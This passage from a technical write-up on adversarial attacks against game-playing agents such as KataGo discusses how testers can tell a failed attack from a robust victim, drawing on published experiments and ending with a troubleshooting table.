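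Randomness isn't always the reason a randomised defence works. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three randomised defences deterministic by using the same random numbers for every image. Two were about as robust as before. The third fell from 88% accuracy under attack to 67%, but alternating between only three noise patterns restored it to 88%. It isn't clear whether the 21-point difference was real protection, because the noise may only have made the attack less effective.

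Lucas and colleagues also show that randomness can help an opponent who gets many attempts. A line that wins 6.25% of games has a 96% chance of winning at least one of 50 games. If the victim made its random choices once and kept them, the same line would have only a 6.25% chance of ever working. This comparison assumes that the opponent keeps repeating one attack. If the opponent can look for new attacks, a deterministic victim also has a drawback, because any line that beats it once will beat it every time.

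### Training on a less random victim first

Stochastic activation pruning, another classifier defence, switches off parts of the network at random. Athalye and colleagues reported that they had broken it completely. Dhillon, one of the defence's designers, and Carlini, one of Athalye's colleagues, corrected this in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The original result came from attacking a faulty copy of the defence. Against the correct version, the attack made the classifier choose a particular wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

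Images designed to fool the same network without the random pruning worked better, fooling the randomised version 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini then combined the two approaches, taking gradients from the ordinary network and testing the results on the randomised one, whose accuracy fell to 0.1%. The randomised network already had the weakness, but it was easier to find on a victim without the randomness.

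*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a similar order for testing. The tester first fixes the randomness and checks that the attack works, then gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate begins to fall. If the attack fails even with the randomness fixed, the attack itself is probably faulty.

The tester could lower a game-playing victim's temperature at first and raise it as the attacker improves. In the toy game with 90% errors, a victim that always plays its most likely move makes all four errors every time, so the attacker wins whenever it plays the eight-move sequence correctly. With the randomness, the attacker would lose 34% of those games, and each loss would make it less likely to play the eight correct moves again. When the tester restores the randomness, the attacker has already learned the sequence and wins 65.6% of games.

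Starting at a low temperature fails if the error isn't the victim's most likely move. A victim that errs 40% of the time at each point never errs at a very low temperature, so the attacker can't find the weakness in the first stage. The tester could instead fix the random seed, so that the victim repeats the same random choices in every game. If the victim has a 50% chance of making each of four errors, one seed in 16 makes it commit all four. If the tester tries seeds at random, the first win still takes about a million games on average, but the attacker can then repeat it as often as needed. The attacker may also learn an exploit that works only for that seed. In this example, it would win every training game but only 6.25% of games against a victim whose seed isn't fixed.

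### Learning to predict the victim

An attacker that can't query the victim's network can train a model of it. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) used records of the victim's play to train an *imitator* alongside the attacker. A third network learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's, while the imitator learns to make the two indistinguishable. The attacker uses the imitator's output to anticipate the victim's actions. Bui and colleagues report that their attackers won or drew substantially more often than earlier ones in four games between simulated robots, including *You Shall Not Pass*.

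A model of a victim that randomizes its moves gives the attacker the probabilities needed to average over the victim's replies. But rare errors take many games to measure. If the victim errs in 1% of its visits to a situation, it takes about 100 visits to observe the error once.

Bui and colleagues also train the imitator to lower the attacker's reward, which makes it a stronger player than the victim. They do this partly because there is little of the victim's play to learn from early in training. But the attacker may then learn to beat the imitator instead of the victim. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors victim plays rock half the time and each other option a quarter of the time. Paper scores 62.5% against it. If the imitator wrongly predicts mostly scissors, the attacker plays rock and scores 50%, the same as it would against a victim who played all three options equally.

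A-MCTS-VM would apply the same idea to KataGo, but Wang and colleagues left it for future work. It would start from a copy of KataGo's network, which requires access to the weights. They expected a model starting from random weights to need even more data than the tens of millions of time steps Bui and colleagues used.

### Direct evidence from games

None of these attacks on game-playing agents changed only the victim's randomness, and the most recent dates from 2024. The closest comparison comes from the three simple poker victims in the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability*. The last two columns show the share of the exact best response's winnings that each attack achieved:

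| Victim | Exact best response, big blinds per hand | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The random victim was the most exploitable of the three, and the learned attacker found almost all of its weakness. The attacker missed far more against the victim that always calls, even though that victim is completely predictable. So randomness doesn't always protect a victim or hide its weaknesses. The comparison can't show more than that, because the three victims differ in much besides randomness and the cards make every game noisy. Local best response assumes that nobody bets again, which suits a victim that only calls but not one that might do anything, so the last column is another case of wrong predictions.

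A direct test would take little compute in Leduc poker, where a computer can find the exact best response almost instantly. A tester could take one trained victim, vary only its temperature, and train an attacker with the same training budget at each setting. Changes in the best response's winnings would measure how much the randomness protects the victim, and changes in the gap between those winnings and the attacker's would measure how much weakness it hides.

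## How can a failed attack be told from a strong agent?

Nobody can calculate $V^*$ in a game as large as Go, so a tester who gets a low win rate has to test the attacker as well as the victim. Several checks can prove that an attack failed, but none of them can prove that the victim is strong, because a better attacker may always exist.

### Opponents that do better than the attacker

The most decisive check is to look for any opponent that scores higher against the same victim. If an opponent with policy $\pi'$ does so, then $V^* \ge V(\pi')$, and the attacker has fallen short by at least

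$$V(\pi') - V(\hat\pi).$$

If that opponent has the same kind of network, search and moves as the attacker, then $V_{\text{net}} \ge V(\pi')$ too, and the whole difference comes from the optimisation gap.

A copy of the victim is always available as a comparison, and as Tseng and colleagues point out, a policy wins half its games against itself. An attacker that wins less than half has therefore missed a better strategy, copying the victim, and its score puts no useful lower bound on exploitability. Training isn't always to blame, because the attacker's network may be too small to copy the victim. An attacker that scores below 50% can still expose a specific weakness if it is otherwise a poor player.

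Simple scripts are also very easy to try. Wang and colleagues tested scripts that placed stones in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's last move, as well as the random and edge-playing ones. None worked well once KataGo used at least 4 visits a move, so their scores are easy to exceed, and a trained attacker that scores below a script has clearly failed.

A later attacker can also show that earlier attackers failed because they were poorly trained. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and retraining, each producing a new victim and a new attacker. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more, which made those three victims look the most robust. The ninth attacker then beat all nine victims, even at 4,096 visits. Every attacker had the same size of network and the same amount of search, so the difference came from training. Tseng and colleagues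 suspect that the three attackers got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked.

### Victims with a known weakness

A tester can also attack a victim whose weakness is already known. One way is to plant it, by changing the victim so that it loses whenever the attacker plays a certain sequence. In the toy game, suppose the victim loses only if the attacker's first few moves match a planted trigger. The chance that random play hits the trigger at least once in 10,000 games depends on its length:

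| Moves in the trigger | Average games per hit | Chance of a hit in 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 91% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 46% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 14% |

If the attack reliably finds planted weaknesses triggered by six moves but not those triggered by eight, its failure against the real victim is evidence against weaknesses with triggers of up to six moves, but provides little evidence about longer ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the planted weaknesses resemble real ones. A real weakness may involve a whole type of position instead of one sequence of moves, which could make it easier or harder to find.

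The seki exploit was in effect a weakness that Wang and colleagues planted by accident, but the cyclic-adversary found the ring instead. Missing a planted weakness therefore doesn't show that an attack failed if the attacker wins another way.

Attacks can be tested on an agent with a known weakness, such as the 2022 KataGo network, which loses 97% of games to the cyclic-adversary at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked this network with an attacker that started from the victim's own weights. The training win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, although their other attacks had made clear progress by then. If the network had not already been known to be beatable, this result could have been mistaken for robustness.

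In smaller games, a tester can measure how much of a victim's weakness an attack finds. Rudolph and colleagues released exact calculations for five games, including phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. A tester could train a victim on that game, calculate the best response to it, and see what share of the best response's winnings the attacker earns. Phantom tic-tac-toe is a harder test than Leduc poker, where Rudolph and colleagues note that an agent meets the same few situations repeatedly, but it is still much easier than Go.

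A simpler check is to attack a deliberately weakened victim. All nine of Tseng and colleagues' retrained victims could be beaten at 1 visit. Such a win shows that the code works and the attacker can learn something, but the failed chess attack of 2020 passed a similar test against an early checkpoint.

Weakened victims are more useful for finding where an attack fails. In another attack on KataGo, Tseng and colleagues raised the victim's search from 4 visits directly to 8. The attacker's win rate fell sharply and training made little progress. They went back and added one visit at a time, and the attacker eventually won 91% of games at 512 visits. A tester who had stopped at 8 visits would have concluded that the victim was strong, when the problem was that the curriculum increased the search too quickly.

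### Longer training and repeated runs

If training an attacker for longer raises its win rate, the shorter attack understated the agent's weakness. The tester learns much less if the win rate stays flat, because the attacker might still improve later. Tseng and colleagues planned to stop training their seventh attacker after 200 million steps, but it began improving noticeably faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million.

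Repeated runs against one frozen victim all have the same $V^*$, so any difference in their true win rates is due to training, and the weaker runs fell short of $V^*$ by at least that difference. Agreement between runs is weak evidence of a strong victim, since a few runs can easily all miss an exploit.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained several attackers against each of several victims, which helps separate luck in the attacker's training from differences between victims. One of their games was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score points by tagging each other with a light beam. They trained five victims by self-play for 25 million steps each, then trained three attackers against each victim for 50 million steps. On average, the attackers got ahead in fewer than 15 million steps, but the results varied widely and some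 victims were much harder to beat than others.

After about 20 million steps, the attackers' average score began to fall. The victims were frozen and couldn't have improved, so the attackers had lost strategies they once had. To guard against this, a tester should save versions of the attacker throughout training, pick the best, and measure its win rate again in new games.

The decline also affects how to read Czempin and Gleave's main comparison, between victims trained by self-play and victims trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to get ahead of the 80-opponent victims as they did against the self-play victims. With longer training, however, the attackers beat the population-trained victims and did worse against the self-play ones, so Czempin and Gleave call self-play more robust to longer attacks. A falling score doesn't support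 that conclusion, because $V^*$ is at least as high as the best score an attacker has reached. A fair comparison would use the best saved version of each attacker.

The results from their second game, Simple Push, are harder to interpret. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The attack failed in the ordinary game but succeeded after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let players send one of 50 signals. The second result doesn't show that the first attack missed a weakness, because the channel may have given the attacker a new way to confuse the victim, and the two versions had different victims. Attacking a victim with a planted weakness in the ordinary game would help to settle whether the attack can miss weaknesses there.

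### Progress that the win rate hides

Win rate is a poor measure of progress when wins are rare. An attacker that wins 1% of its games has a 61% chance of winning none of 50. The final score of a Go game gives more information. Suppose the attacker's average losing margin shrinks from 150 points to 120, with a standard deviation of 60 points between games. If 50 games were sampled before the change and 50 after, the expected difference would be 2.5 times its standard error, even if the attacker lost every game.

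The cyclic-adversary lost to KataGo at 4,096 visits by smaller and smaller margins from about 250 million training steps. It still struggled to beat victims with search until nearly 500 million steps, when its win rate rose steeply.

A shrinking margin doesn't guarantee that wins will follow, because the attacker may just be learning to lose by less, which KataGo's training rewards slightly. In Tseng and colleagues' attacks, an ordinary loss counted as about −1 and losing the whole board as −1.35. The tester should therefore look at the games too. Midway through training, the cyclic-adversary often set traps that KataGo could still escape until fewer than three moves before the capture. Successful attacks at 4,096 visits seemed to need traps that were inescapable at least three moves before the capture, so traps that closed earlier were a second sign of progress.

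An attacker's lost games can also show whether it lost through its own mistakes. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team reviewed ten games that the cyclic-adversary had lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or one with a single stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. KataGo won those four because of the adversary's mistakes, and a better attacker would have beaten it.

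Recording which positions the attacker reaches helps a tester judge whether several runs tried different things. Tseng and colleagues mapped where on the board each attacker's ring formed, and one attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Ten such runs would explore little more than one does. But the grid-world experiments showed that reaching many positions doesn't prove an attack was thorough.

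The training win rate can also be too high. While training one attacker, Tseng and colleagues found that 59% of games reached the move limit. The program scored these unfinished games as they stood, so the attacker could win by stalling in a position it would lose if play continued. Counting such games as losses reduced their share to 22%, and a harsher penalty reduced it to zero. In other attacks, the attacker did much better in training than in evaluation because the victim chose its moves differently in the two settings.

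### Attacks on hardened KataGo

The cyclic-adversary won 0 of 50 games against the May 2023 KataGo network at 32 visits, but this attacker was outdated. Its weights dated from before KataGo's developers began retraining the network with practice positions chosen from the attacker's games. Zero wins in 50 games puts this attacker's true win rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence, but that limit does not apply to an attacker trained against the new network.

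Wang and colleagues then revived the attack with further training, and it won 7 of 40 games even at 100,000 visits. Tseng and colleagues saw the same pattern with later KataGo networks and with a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network:

| Victim | Earlier attacker | After training against the new defences | Extra GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 |
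| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 293 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 409 |

All four new attackers captured rings. The attacker that won 91% of games at 512 visits found a different trick against the December 2023 network. It started from an early version of the cyclic-adversary that hadn't yet learned to rely on rings. KataGo needlessly gave it two stones, then couldn't recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

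The 47% win rate against the May 2023 network is evidence of a specific weakness, because the attacker used a small network, searched only 600 visits and won by a capture that human players can easily prevent. It doesn't raise the lower bound on exploitability, because a copy of the victim would win 50% of games against it.

The compute needed for the new attack suggests that retraining did help KataGo. The original attack started from random weights and reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. The attack on the May 2023 network started with a working ring exploit and reached only 47% after another 1,155 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated by eye that a 90% win rate would take about 10,000 GPU-days.

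Other factors account for some of that extra compute. The May 2023 network was larger, with 60 blocks instead of 40 and 320 channels instead of 256, so each evaluation took roughly 2.3 times as much computation. Two crashes also wasted training time. The compute used in a successful attack is only an upper bound on the minimum needed. The attack on the May 2024 network took just 293 extra GPU-days, although that network had received more defensive training.

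Win rates against victims with more search also suggest that the May 2024 network is somewhat harder to exploit. The original cyclic-adversary won 72% of games against a victim using 10 million visits, but the best attacker of the May 2024 network won 56% when that network used only 65,536. These results are for particular attackers, so a better attack could still narrow the difference.

### A stalled attack from 2024

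Tseng and colleagues tested their ninth victim with a new attacker that had not trained against any of the earlier eight. The attacker won 81% of games when the victim searched with 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where it stopped improving. With no other evidence, a tester might conclude that enough search made this victim safe.

The attacker had already beaten a weaker version of the victim, so its training worked at least that far. A second attacker, with different starting weights, seemed to confirm that the victim was strong. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Other opponents show that both attacks had failed:

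| Opponent | Blocks in its network | Its own visits | Win rate against the victim at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new attacker | 6 | 600 | 4% |
| Second new attacker | 6 | 600 | 5% |
| Ninth attacker from the nine rounds | 6 | 600 | 59% |
| Original KataGo network | 40 | 4,096 | 66% |

The original KataGo's result shows that $V^*$ is at least about 66%, so the first attacker fell at least 62 points short. The ninth attacker had the same network size and amount of search, so at least 55 of those points were due to the optimisation gap. Even without these two opponents, it would have been clear that the first attacker fell far short, because a copy of the victim would score 50%.

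The reason for the failure is less clear. The first attacker, including its starting weights, had used 1,401 GPU-days of training, compared with 7,337 for the ninth attacker and its predecessors. It may have needed more time, or its starting weights may have led it to a poor exploit. Tseng and colleagues note that its training curve fits either a permanent plateau or a pause before a sudden improvement. Lack of practice against stronger victims can't explain the failure by itself, because the ninth attacker had also trained only against victims with up to 512 visits. A good next step would be to check the attacker's losing margin at 4,096 visits. If the margin was shrinking, the tester should continue training. Otherwise, the tester should start again from different weights.

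### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker loses every training game | Too few wins to learn from | Start with weaker victims or near the end of a winning line |
| It wins some games, always in the same way, then stops improving | A local exploit | Block that exploit and restart from random weights |
| All runs reach similar positions | Poor exploration | Vary the starting positions or add an exploration bonus |
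| Its win rate is flat, but its losing margin shrinks or its traps get longer | Training is unfinished | Keep training and review some games |
| Its win rate falls late in training | The attacker has lost a working exploit | Test earlier saved versions in new games |
| Its win rate drops when the victim gets stronger and doesn't recover | Too large a step in the curriculum | Return to the last victim it beat and use smaller steps |
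| It wins in training but not in evaluation | Different victim settings, or stalling until the move limit | Match the settings and count unfinished games as losses |
| It reaches winning positions but lets the victim escape | Wrong predictions of the victim's replies | Simulate some of the victim's search |
| Its results swing widely against a victim that plays randomly | Noisy training games | Play more games per update, or reduce the randomness at first |
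| It scores lower when it has more moves to choose from | A failure of search or training | Start from the strategy it learned with fewer moves |
| Only opponents with larger networks do better | Possibly too small a network | Train a larger attacker, or train the small one to copy a better opponent |
| An old attacker fails against a retrained victim | An outdated attacker | Continue training it, and also start a new attack |
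| It misses a planted weakness and finds no other | An attack that isn't sensitive enough | Fix the attack before testing the real victim |
| It passes these checks but still can't beat the victim | A strong victim, or an unfamiliar kind of weakness | Plant a different kind of weakness and repeat the attack |
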